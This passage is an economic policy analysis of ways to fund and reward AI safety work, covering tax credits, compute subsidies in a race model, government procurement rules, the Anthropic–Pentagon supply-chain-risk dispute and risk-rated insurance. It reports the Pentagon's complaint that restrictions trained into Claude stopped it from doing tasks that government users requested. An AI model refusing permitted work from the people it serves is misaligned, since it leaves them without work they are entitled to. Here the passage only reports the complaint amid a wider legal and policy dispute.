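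Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found that companies both increased their R&D and relabeled other expenses as R&D. Many firms reported R&D at or just above the thresholds for the tax cuts, and the program raised reported R&D by an estimated 25 percent at large firms in 2011. Chinese accounting rules classify R&D as an administrative expense. Other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the thresholds, which suggests that firms reported some of them as R&D. Chen and colleagues estimate that 24.2 percent of reported R&D was relabeled.

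If the same share of the developer's new $165 million safety budget were relabeled spending, only about $125 million would fund actual safety work. The credit would still cost $41 million but would add $25 million of safety work, or about 60 cents per dollar. It would then be worth its cost only if the research had substantial benefits beyond the company.

The Chinese figure may not apply to other countries. Chen and colleagues say relabeling is probably more severe in developing economies, and the rise in British patents suggests that much of the British response was real. But safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research than R&D is from office expenses, so an AI safety credit could lead to more relabeling than an ordinary research credit.

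Chen and colleagues also compared the threshold with an ordinary credit that pays the same rate on all R&D. In their simulations, the ordinary credit leads to more research when relabeling is difficult, but the threshold can do better when relabeling is easy, because fewer firms claim the benefit and tax officials can concentrate on them. This advantage would be small for ten frontier developers, since officials could audit all ten under either system. A threshold also gives developers no reason to do more once they have passed it.

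American tax credits for "angel" investors, who put their own money into young companies, had a similar problem. According to Howell's NBER summary, these credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18 percent but did not seem to create more high-tech companies or jobs. Company insiders and founders' relatives often took stakes they would have bought anyway and relabeled them as angel investments. Professional investors hoping for enormous returns mostly ignored the credits. One told the researchers, "I'm more focused on the big win than offsetting a loss." An AI developer that expects a huge payoff from being first may treat a safety credit the same way.

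### What the Orphan Drug Act rewarded

Arbel cites the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 as the precedent for an AI safety credit. The Act rewards companies for developing drugs for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. It offers grants, seven years of protection from competitors, and a tax credit that covered half the cost of clinical trials until Congress cut it to a quarter.

The blog Healthcare Economist counts 10 orphan drug approvals in the 1970s and 564 between 1983 and 2019. These totals don't separate the effect of the Orphan Drug Act from that of decades of progress in biology, or the effect of the Act's tax credit from that of its seven-year monopoly.

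*Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008) examined new clinical trials across a large set of rare diseases. The Orphan Drug Act led to a significant and lasting increase in trials for the more common of these diseases, but its effect was more limited for the rarest. Yin argues that this is because a tax credit makes research cheaper but doesn't raise the revenue from a successful drug.

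Likewise, even with a 50 percent credit, a developer that cares only about profit will fund a $100 million AI safety project only if the project is worth at least $50 million to it. Research that mainly protects strangers may be worth far less, like a drug for a disease with a few hundred patients. Prizes and purchase commitments can encourage work that has no market, because they create revenue for it.

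Companies also found ways to use the Act's definitions. One is to divide a common disease into narrow subtypes, each with fewer than 200,000 patients, which is known as "salami slicing". Another is to seek orphan status for a treatment that already exists. The *Orphan Drug Timeline* from KEI, a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, cites the use of the Act to raise the price of hydroxyprogesterone caproate, a drug used to prevent premature birth, from $10 to $1,500 a dose. Pharmacies had been preparing the drug for years. The main reward was the monopoly, not the tax credit, but it still went to a company selling a treatment that patients could already get.

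KEI also noted in January 2016 that 47 percent of 45 newly approved drugs qualified for the orphan drug credit. Many serious diseases are rare, so this doesn't prove abuse, but it does show that a supposedly narrow category can cover much of an industry. A safety credit with a broad list of eligible fields, like ARI's, would similarly encourage developers to carve out and claim whichever part of an ordinary project fits the list.

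### Cheaper compute in a race

A credit pays for safety work, at least on paper, while cheaper compute helps with everything a developer does. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model developers that race to build a powerful AI system. Each buys compute and divides it between safety and performance, according to these formulas:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

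safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance grow with the compute used for them. The exponent θ describes how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as the system becomes more powerful.

Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so a score of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of all developers' combined performance, so each is tempted to move compute from safety to performance. A disaster harms all of them.

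For identical developers, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if:

θ > α/β

To see why, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the condition is that θ exceeds 1. If a developer quadruples its compute for both purposes, its performance doubles. If θ is 2, the greater difficulty of making a stronger system safe outweighs the extra safety work, and the safety score falls by half. A developer whose odds of avoiding a disaster were 9 to 1 now has odds of 4.5 to 1, so its chance of avoiding one drops from 90 to 82 percent. If θ is 0.5, the same expansion raises that chance from 90 to about 93 percent.

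A compute subsidy could therefore increase the danger even if developers kept spending the same share on safety. The paper does not estimate θ for frontier models. It cites one study in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly as they grew, but this is weak evidence about whether future systems will become harder to control.

In the model, subsidizing only the most careful developer works better if the subsidy is enormous, because rivals then have almost no chance of catching up and the favored developer can spend heavily on safety. This result assumes the prize for winning is fixed. If a more powerful system is worth more even without competition, the developer still has a reason to put compute into performance.

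Smaller subsidies are riskier. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety, because the rivals cut corners to keep up and the careful developer may not be able to make up the difference. The paper's main test compares subsidizing the careful developer with giving the same subsidy to its rival, rather than with no subsidy. Helping the careful developer is the better choice if the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, but only if the winner of the race is the only developer that can cause a disaster.

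"Safety-conscious" can also mean fearing a disaster more, rather than believing that safety is harder to achieve. In that case, it is often better to subsidize the less careful developer. Being ahead relieves some of the pressure on it to cut corners, while the careful developer is less inclined to cut corners when its rival is ahead. This is a strange basis for policy, because a government that followed it would reward carelessness and developers would soon notice.

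Jensen and his coauthors checked these results by computer at many combinations of values but did not prove them. The results are most useful as a warning against unconditional subsidies. In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen suggests that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit is "probably much better" than simply changing the price of compute.

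### When customers also invest in safety

Developers sell to businesses that do their own safety work, and a subsidy can displace some of that work. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy models one AI provider and several competing business customers. Safety training by the provider helps all the customers, while training by a customer helps only that customer. The provider may invest too little because it must bargain over fees and captures only part of the value its safety work creates.

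In a simplified version of his model, ten customers pay by subscription, safety training costs the same for everyone, and each customer gets useful safety equal to the square root of the provider's investment. Total cost is lowest when the provider invests 25 units. If the provider captures only half of the gains in bargaining, it invests 6.25 units. A 50 percent subsidy raises its investment to 25 units.

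The subsidy may not make the product safer. Suppose each customer wants 8 units of safety. Before the subsidy, the provider supplies 2.5 and the customer adds 5.5. Afterward, the provider supplies 5 and the customer adds only 3, so the total is still 8. The ten customers together save 25 units of cost and the provider spends 18.75 more, so the industry reaches the same level of safety more cheaply, partly at taxpayers' expense.

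In this case, subsidizing the customers' own safety work would raise the total, but subsidizing the provider would do so only when customers have stopped investing in their own. Tsoy suggests that a regulator could recover part of the provider's subsidy by raising taxes on the firms that benefit.

His model covers only smaller failures, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophic risk. Customers have little reason to pay to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm other people, so a subsidy for work on catastrophic risk would displace less private spending. It would also need to cover more of the cost.

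### Where public money goes now

Governments have mostly funded outside researchers rather than frontier developers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million (roughly $36 million), with grants of up to £1 million each. OpenAI, a frontier developer, contributed about £5.6 million of the total.

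The fund is large for an academic field but tiny compared with industry spending. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, well over a hundred times the size of the fund. A comparison with developers' safety budgets would be more useful, but developers don't publish those in a consistent form.

Public compute also goes mainly to academics and smaller companies. The US government's National AI Research Resource, which serves researchers and educators, began as a pilot in January 2024, using computing time and other services contributed by federal agencies and companies. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. In Britain, the £225 million Isambard-AI supercomputer opened in 2025 with about 5,400 advanced chips. Elon Musk's company xAI had installed 100,000 of them in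 a single data center the year before.

The European Union's plans are larger. Its "AI factories" give researchers, startups and small businesses access to public supercomputers. In February 2025, the European Commission also announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips for training very large models. These could serve companies trying to reach the frontier. Their main purpose is to make Europe more competitive, so they resemble the general compute subsidy in Jensen's model more than a reward for safety.

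The evidence on additionality supports giving safety grants to academics. A university group that can't afford to run an experiment will probably use a grant to run it, while a developer with billions of dollars can use the grant to pay for work it had already planned. Public funding also seems to keep results more open. Howell and her coauthors studied researchers at 22 American universities and found that when federal funding fell, the researchers published less and were twice as likely to be named as inventors on patents. Part of the reason was a shift toward private funders, which often claim rights to the results. Gifts from AI companies may therefore be a poor replacement for public grants if the goal is safety methods that every developer can use.

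Academics can't do all of the safety research, because they often lack access to a developer's unreleased models, its training records and the computing power to repeat its largest experiments. A government could require a developer to provide such access in return for any tax credit or compute. The government would then get some benefit even if the developer did no extra safety research of its own.

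## Whether government purchasing rules change what suppliers do

A government can also reward safety by choosing whose products it buys with money it would have spent anyway. US federal agencies spend roughly $750 billion a year on contracts, and most of the suppliers also sell to private customers. A purchasing rule could therefore also change the products those customers buy.

### Conditions, preferences and buyer subsidies

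A condition of sale shuts out any supplier that doesn't meet it, while a scoring preference lets every supplier bid but favors the safer ones. With a 10 percent price preference, for example, officials would treat an audited developer's $108 million bid as $97.2 million. The audited developer would beat an unaudited rival's $100 million bid, and taxpayers would pay $8 million more than the lowest price. The rival could still win by bidding below $97.2 million.

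A subsidy to private buyers, such as Arbel's proposed tax credit for businesses that choose certified AI services, directly affects private sales. Conditions and preferences in government purchasing affect those sales only if they spread beyond government contracts, which can happen in several ways.

The simplest way for government purchasing rules to affect private customers too is through a shared product line. Suppose a supplier can add a required safeguard to its whole product for $2 million, or build a separate government version for $5 million. It will add the safeguard for everyone unless it would lose more than $3 million in profit from private customers who dislike the change.

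Certification can spread from federal contracts to private sales because its cost is mostly fixed. A $1 million audit costs a developer the same whether one customer sees the report or a thousand do, so once a federal contract has covered the audit, the developer can offer private customers the same assurance at almost no extra cost. Other buyers may also copy the rule. A hospital with no AI specialists can ask for the certificate that federal agencies require instead of designing its own tests.

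Spillovers can also be negative, as Simcoe and Toffel (2014) point out in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*. If suppliers cannot expand, government demand leaves less for private buyers. A federal audit rule could have this effect by occupying the few auditors able to assess a frontier developer. A fixed pass mark can also lead suppliers to settle just above it when they would otherwise have done more.

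### Green buildings in California

Simcoe and Toffel studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a certification scheme run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council. The rules did not apply to private developers. Using data from 2001 to 2008, the researchers compared 26 of these cities with 180 others of similar size and similar rates of Toyota Prius ownership, which they used as a sign of how much residents cared about the environment.

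In cities with a purchasing rule, private developers registered 2.1 more buildings a year for LEED certification, an increase of about 30 percent. The cities themselves registered 0.56 more, so the spillover to private developers was nearly four times the direct effect. Private registrations also rose by about 12 percent in neighboring cities that had no rule.

Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock. Developers were waiting for local architects and contractors to learn about green building, and the architects and contractors were waiting for customers. A city's commitment to build green gave the architects and contractors a reason to train. About 9 more a year earned a LEED credential in cities with a rule, though this estimate is less certain. Two other explanations fit the data less well. If the rules had worked by raising awareness, they should have had more effect in greener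 cities, and if they had worked by making suppliers cut prices, they should have had more effect in smaller markets. The researchers found neither pattern.

These figures are weaker causal evidence than they appear. When the researchers compared trends before and after each rule, the increase in private registrations was still statistically significant in neighboring cities but not in the cities with the rules. Professionals in the neighboring cities had also begun earning LEED credentials faster before the rules took effect, perhaps because of the public debate. Developers who register a building only declare that they intend to certify it, and the study did not measure the buildings' energy savings.

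AI auditing may be in a similar deadlock, because auditors have little reason to expand until developers buy more audits, and developers can't buy audits that nobody can perform. A federal requirement would guarantee auditors some work. But Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results to markets where government buys little or where buyers gain little directly. Their results come from construction, where government accounts for 26 percent of US spending on maintenance and repair, and certified buildings command rents 3 to 5 percent higher. An audit of catastrophic risk doesn't offer business customers a comparably concrete benefit.

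### Energy labels and appliance rebates

In 1993, President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that qualified for Energy Star, the EPA's energy-efficiency label. Simcoe and Toffel cite a study suggesting that this preference led to more innovation in efficient electronics.

For years, though, the EPA mostly took manufacturers' word that their products qualified. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Energy Star Program* that its investigators had posed as manufacturers and submitted 20 fictitious products. They obtained the label for 15, including a gasoline-powered alarm clock. The EPA then began requiring independent testing.

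Buyer subsidies have a different weakness, low additionality. In *Consumers' Response to State Energy-Efficient Appliance Rebate Programs*, Houde and Aldy (2017) studied about $300 million of federal stimulus money that states used for rebates on efficient appliances. Most recipients would have bought an efficient appliance anyway, and many had delayed the purchase by a few weeks to collect the rebate. Houde and Aldy concluded that the program probably had very little effect on long-term energy use.

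Arbel doesn't say how many foreign manufacturers redesigned their products to qualify for energy-efficiency incentives, or what the incentives cost. His AI credit could be expensive. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*) and $16.8 billion in the third quarter (a Bloomberg figure cited by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If Anthropic's models were certified and every sale qualified, a 10 percent credit would have cost taxpayers $3.3 billion in nine months, even if Anthropic had changed nothing to get certified.

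The developer could also capture the credit by raising its price. A business with a $1 million bill would get $100,000 back, so the developer could raise the bill to about $1.11 million without leaving the customer worse off than with no credit. The higher price is partly intended, since it is the developer's reward for getting certified. But the reward grows with sales, while most of the cost of making a model safer does not, so the credit would pay the largest developers too much or the smallest too little.

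### What FedRAMP costs and what it secures

Since 2011, the US government has run a security review for cloud services that hold federal data, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). A provider hires an approved outside assessor to test its service against a set of controls, typically more than 300. One agency then decides whether to authorize the service, and other agencies can reuse its work.

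In *Cloud Security* (2024), GAO collected estimates of authorization costs that ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because agencies and providers counted costs differently. Authorization often took more than a year. A provider that spends $2 million on authorization and keeps 20 percent of its sales as profit would need $10 million in federal sales to break even. A small company may never sell that much, however secure its product is.

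By late 2024, after 13 years, FedRAMP had authorized roughly 350 services. It then began replacing much of the paperwork with automated checks, and authorized more than 100 services in fiscal year 2025, over twice as many as the year before. The General Services Administration, which runs the program, said the wait for authorization had fallen to about five weeks.

Agencies weakened the FedRAMP requirement by ignoring it. In *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), GAO found that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed had used cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorized, including one agency that was using 90 of them. A supplier that can sell to an agency without authorization has much less reason to pay for it.

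There is little evidence on whether FedRAMP-authorized services are more secure. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's Exchange Online, an authorized service, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. A federal review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. It also recommended that FedRAMP re-examine authorized services after serious incidents. The breach shows that a supplier can pass a detailed review and still have serious weaknesses. It doesn't prove that the program failed, because services without authorization might have fared worse.

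FedRAMP's influence on other customers is mixed. State and local governments have copied it through a similar scheme run by a nonprofit, GovRAMP. But large providers also built separate government clouds, such as Amazon's GovCloud, and protections added there do not automatically reach ordinary customers. Frontier developers could likewise build a separate version for agencies if the conditions were expensive enough to meet.

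### Defense contractors who graded themselves

The Pentagon required contractors that handled sensitive unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements by the end of 2017, but at first it let them judge their own compliance. A 2019 audit by the department's inspector general found deficiencies at all nine contractors it assessed, including weak passwords and missing multifactor authentication.

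The Pentagon later required contractors to report a score between −203 and 110. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, reported 104 in January 2021. The next year an outside consultant put the score at −142. According to the Justice Department, the company did not correct its reported score until June 2023, after federal investigators had served a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case. This is an extreme example, but the reporting system had no check that would have caught it.

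The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Pentagon announced in 2019, replaces many of these self-assessments with certification by an outside assessor every three years. The Pentagon expects about 76,600 companies to need certification, roughly a third of those the program covers. It estimates that certification will cost a small company about $105,000 each time. The estimate excludes the cost of the security measures, since the company was already supposed to have them.

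The change has been slow. The Pentagon simplified the program in 2021 but did not start putting it into contracts until November 10, 2025, and at first most contractors only had to assess themselves. Its schedule made outside certification a standard condition for new contracts involving sensitive information only from November 10, 2026, almost nine years after the original deadline. It is too early to know whether certified contractors suffer fewer breaches. Contractors also choose and pay their own assessors, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

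### What Washington asks of AI suppliers

The AI purchasing rules that the White House issued in 2025 mostly protect the government as a customer. Memos in April told agencies to keep control of their data, avoid depending on one vendor, and test AI before using it for high-impact decisions, such as who receives public benefits. An executive order in July told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Guidance in December told them to write those two requirements into contracts and to get basic documentation from developers. None of these rules makes an outside audit of catastrophic risk a condition of sale.

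Congress came somewhat closer in December 2025, when it passed a defense policy law directing the Pentagon to build on existing programs such as CMMC to develop security standards for AI suppliers. These standards would help protect models from theft and tampering, but they would not ensure that the models themselves are safe.

Brundage and colleagues want government contracts to require audits, with the strictest terms for high-stakes uses such as health and defense. They also want contracts to require insurance that explicitly covers AI-related risks, through either a specialized or a general policy. Otherwise, a general business policy may not mention AI, leaving the developer and its insurer to argue after an accident about whether it applies. An agency could check for explicit coverage by reading the policy, so this condition would be easier to enforce than a promise to be careful.

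CMMC's history is a reason to require outside audits from the start. But if auditors are scarce, a sudden requirement could leave agencies with only one or two eligible developers. Agencies could instead begin by giving audited developers a scoring preference, then require audits once enough auditors are available.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Officials can also use purchasing power to make a developer remove its own limits on how its models are used. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to deploy models on classified government networks. The company refused to let its AI model, Claude, be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

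In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such terms, and Anthropic refused. On March 3 he formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk" under a 2018 law on federal purchasing. The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defense work.

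The department argued that it could not rely on Claude to work when needed. Restrictions that Anthropic had trained into the model had prevented it from performing tasks that government users requested. Officials said they feared that a critical defense system might fail to engage. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

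Anthropic called the designation retaliation for its public statements on AI safety. It also argued that Congress wrote the law to deal with hostile foreign actors and that the Pentagon had not followed proper procedure before the designation, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

Two courts reached different results under different laws. On August 27, a federal judge in California set aside a parallel designation. The statute behind it required sabotage or subversion by an adversary, which the judge found did not describe a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority held that training restrictions into a model counts as "manipulating" it, whatever the motive. It rejected the retaliation claim, finding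 that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By November 20, the court had not decided and the Pentagon's exclusion remained in force. Morse predicted that day that the court would probably agree to a rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.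 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

A military has good reason to want control over how its systems behave, but it could have ended the contract and bought from another developer. The designation went further by making Claude a liability for every company that does defense work. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed the figure. Investors were still willing to buy its shares, and the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed them in November, according to Adevărul.

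Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that developers cannot keep their promises on safety "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Fear of such a designation would also weaken a purchasing preference for safety. For example, a usage limit might earn a developer $50 million in extra profit from agencies that prefer it. If there is also a 10 percent chance that later officials will exclude the developer over that limit, costing it $1 billion, the expected loss is $100 million, so the developer does better without the limit.

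Purchasing rules would run into this conflict less often if they rewarded audits, testing and protection against theft rather than limits on what the government itself may do. Congress could also narrow the 2018 law to cover only malicious conduct, which would protect safeguards that a developer openly discloses.

### Developers that sell little to governments

Purchasing rules have little influence on developers that barely need government customers. Anthropic's share prospectus puts government agency contracts at less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The exclusion may have lowered this share, but even the full $200 million Pentagon contract would have been 0.6 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of their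 chatbots for $1, presumably because they valued a foothold in government more than the income.

A government that buys little from a developer can still get it to take inexpensive precautions. Suppose a developer has $40 billion in annual revenue, gets 1 percent of that from federal agencies, and keeps a quarter of those federal sales, $100 million, as profit. It would accept a $5 million annual audit to keep these customers, but not a month's delay to a major release if, as in the earlier example, the delay would cost it $500 million. Purchasing rules can therefore get such a developer to accept audits, documentation and perhaps insurance, but not restraint that costs more than it earns from federal sales.

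Government customers may also matter for reasons other than revenue. Anthropic warned investors that official hostility could damage its relationships with customers and partners. Official approval might strengthen those relationships, although a public ban probably attracts more attention than a certificate.

The government can also influence AI developers indirectly, through companies that resell or use their models. Cloud providers accounted for 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Agencies also buy from large cloud companies and could require them to supply only audited models for federal work. They could extend this requirement to contractors, just as the Pentagon extended its ban on Claude to them. A developer that sells nothing directly to the government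 might then need an audit to keep some of its private customers.

This still leaves out developers whose customers do no government work, including many abroad. A tax credit for buyers would reach the developers that sell to American businesses, but it would do little about a model that anyone can download for free, because the user has no bill to reduce.

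## Whether risk-rated insurance premiums make the insured safer

A developer that sells nothing to a government may still need insurance. General liability and cyber policies are practically a condition of doing business with large companies, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. If the insurer charges a risk-rated premium, one based on the policyholder's own measured risk or loss record, a safer developer pays less. But insurance also creates moral hazard, so buying it could make a developer more or less careful.

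### What a discount has to beat

Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of owing $100 million in damages. A precaution that costs $500,000 a year would halve that chance, saving $1 million a year in expected damages. An uninsured developer would pay for the precaution, but one with full cover at a fixed premium would not, because the insurer would keep the whole saving. This loss of incentive is called moral hazard.

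The insurer can restore the incentive by sharing the saving. A discount of $700,000 would leave the developer $200,000 better off for taking the precaution, and the insurer $300,000 better off. A discount of $400,000 would change nothing. The general condition is:

premium discount + saving on uninsured losses > cost of the precaution

The second term comes mainly from the deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. With a $10 million deductible, halving the risk would save the developer only $100,000 a year in expected deductible payments. Without a premium discount, the deductible would have to exceed $50 million to make the precaution worthwhile, which would leave less than half the loss insured.

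A discount also fails if the insurer cannot tell whether the developer took the precaution. The developer could take the $700,000 discount, skip the work and come out $700,000 ahead instead of $200,000. Insurers therefore pay for inspections. They can also refuse to cover firms that lack basic safeguards, or deny claims from firms that broke the terms of their policies. Trout adds that some insurers coach their customers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter regulation.

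Weil and Arnold also warn that if safe harbors or weak enforcement shield developers from liability, premiums will stop tracking the risk to the public.

### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

Gas stations store fuel in underground tanks, and a corroded steel tank can leak into drinking water. Owners can prevent most leaks by installing tanks that don't corrode. In the late 1980s, the US government began requiring owners to have at least $1 million of coverage for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund to provide it, financed mainly by fuel taxes. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition.

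By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made owners buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference to study whether risk-rated prices prevent leaks.

Private insurers looked closely at the tanks when setting premiums. One charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A past leak raised the premium by 10 to 20 percent. Over 30 years, a double-walled tank saved more than $5,300 in premiums, measured in present value, which exceeded its extra cost of about $2,600 to $3,000.

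| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell everywhere as federal technical standards for tanks came into force. But the leak rate fell further in Michigan than in Illinois, by 1.53 leaks per 100 facilities. Yin and colleagues calculate that this difference amounts to about 3,200 leaks prevented over eight years and around $400 million saved in cleanup costs.

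That may overstate the effect, because Michigan started with more leaks and so had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 leaks per 100 facilities. On that comparison, the switch to private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

Tank owners in Michigan seem to have achieved this by closing or replacing their leakiest tanks sooner. Gas station closures don't explain it, since the share that closed was almost the same in Illinois. Owners could also have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, but this was risky because regulators required a site inspection whenever an owner removed a tank, and the penalty for failing to report a suspected leak was $11,000 a day.

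The study compares risk-rated insurance with a cheap flat-rate fund, so it does not show that insured owners are more careful than owners who pay for their own leaks. But many gas stations were small businesses that could not realistically have paid for their own, because a serious leak could easily cost more than the station was worth.

### Fewer injuries or fewer claims

Workers' compensation insurance pays employees who are hurt at work, and employers pay the premiums. Michael Moore and W. Kip Viscusi (1989) combined wage data from a 1982 survey with new government figures on workplace deaths. They estimated that death rates would be more than 20 percent higher without this insurance, because its effect on employers' incentives outweighed any moral hazard.

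This figure comes from extrapolating differences in benefits to a world with no benefits. It also does not isolate the effect of risk-rated premiums. Workers' compensation makes employers responsible for injuries even when they were not at fault, and that responsibility could produce part of the effect with or without an insurer.

Under experience rating, a firm's premium depends on its own past claims. *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007) graded the research by its quality, quantity and consistency. It found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries, and strong evidence that actual citations and penalties from safety regulators do. Tompa, Cullen and McLeod's *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating* (2012) again rated the evidence for experience rating as moderate.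 Six studies linked the introduction of experience rating to fewer injuries, and seven linked stronger experience rating to fewer and less severe injuries.

Most of this research relies on insurance claims, which can fall even when workplaces are no safer. Ontario's main program shows how. At the end of each year, it adjusted a firm's premium by this formula:

surcharge = rating factor × (actual claim costs − expected claim costs)

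A negative result is a rebate. A firm with expected costs of $100,000, actual costs of $60,000 and a rating factor of 50 percent would get $20,000 back. It would get the same rebate whether it prevented $40,000 of injuries or kept $40,000 of injuries out of the claims record.

*Analysis of the experience-rating program in Ontario, Canada* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) examined how firms' claims varied with the rating factor between 1998 and 2007. The table shows the change in claims associated with a 10 percent higher rating factor, such as 55 percent instead of 50 percent.

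| Outcome | Associated change |
|---|---|
| Days that workers spent on benefits | −3.7% |
| Claims involving time off work | −1.4% |
| Claims involving no time off work | +0.4% |
| Denied claims | +4.4% |
| All claims | No significant change |
| Permanent impairment claims | No significant change |

Firms with higher rating factors had fewer claims for time off work, but more claims without time off and more denied claims. If they had made their workplaces much safer, they should have had fewer claims in total. The Institute for Work & Health, where Tompa works, concluded that the program seemed to encourage employers to manage injuries after they happened more than to prevent them. Some of these practices could have helped workers, such as finding them suitable tasks while they recovered. But unions feared that employers were discouraging workers from reporting injuries or pressing them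 to return too early, and the study could not distinguish between these practices.

Ontario raised the rating factor for all firms in 2004, and almost every kind of claim then fell. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2013) notes that these declines were in line with longer-term trends, so the change in premiums may not have caused them. *A Comparative Analysis of the Financial Incentives of Two Distinct Experience-Rating Programs* (2016) found that firms in both Ontario and British Columbia responded to past premium adjustments. But that study also measured claims, and Mansfield (2012) observes that economists often leave open whether fewer claims mean safer work or claim suppression.

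Premiums based on an AI developer's reported incidents would tempt the developer to hide incidents, as would the incident bonuses discussed earlier. Basing premiums on visible precautions, as the fuel tank insurers mostly did, would reduce that temptation.

### Compulsory car insurance

Many American states made car insurance compulsory after 1970. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) tests whether this made drivers less careful, using data from all 50 states and Washington, DC, for 1970 to 1998. The laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9 percent. Cohen and Dehejia used this drop to estimate the effect on people who bought insurance only because they had to, and found that each one-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised traffic deaths by about 2 percent.

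Together, these two estimates imply that compulsory insurance raised deaths by nearly 5 percent. But when Cohen and Dehejia measured the laws' effect on deaths directly, their main estimate was slightly negative and not statistically significant, and other versions gave different results. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully once driving without insurance was illegal, which would have offset some of the harm. The mixed results make the 2 percent figure less certain.

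Other studies have similar findings. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for the accidents they cause, raised deaths by about 6 percent. *On the Road Again* finds higher death rates where states raised the minimum amount of cover between 1982 and 2006.

Insurers could do less about careless driving than about leaking tanks. They knew a driver's age and accident record, but in those years they could not watch anyone drive. Drivers also could not make a single purchase, like a double-walled tank, that almost eliminated the danger and that an inspector could verify.

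### Inspectors and peer ratings in nuclear power

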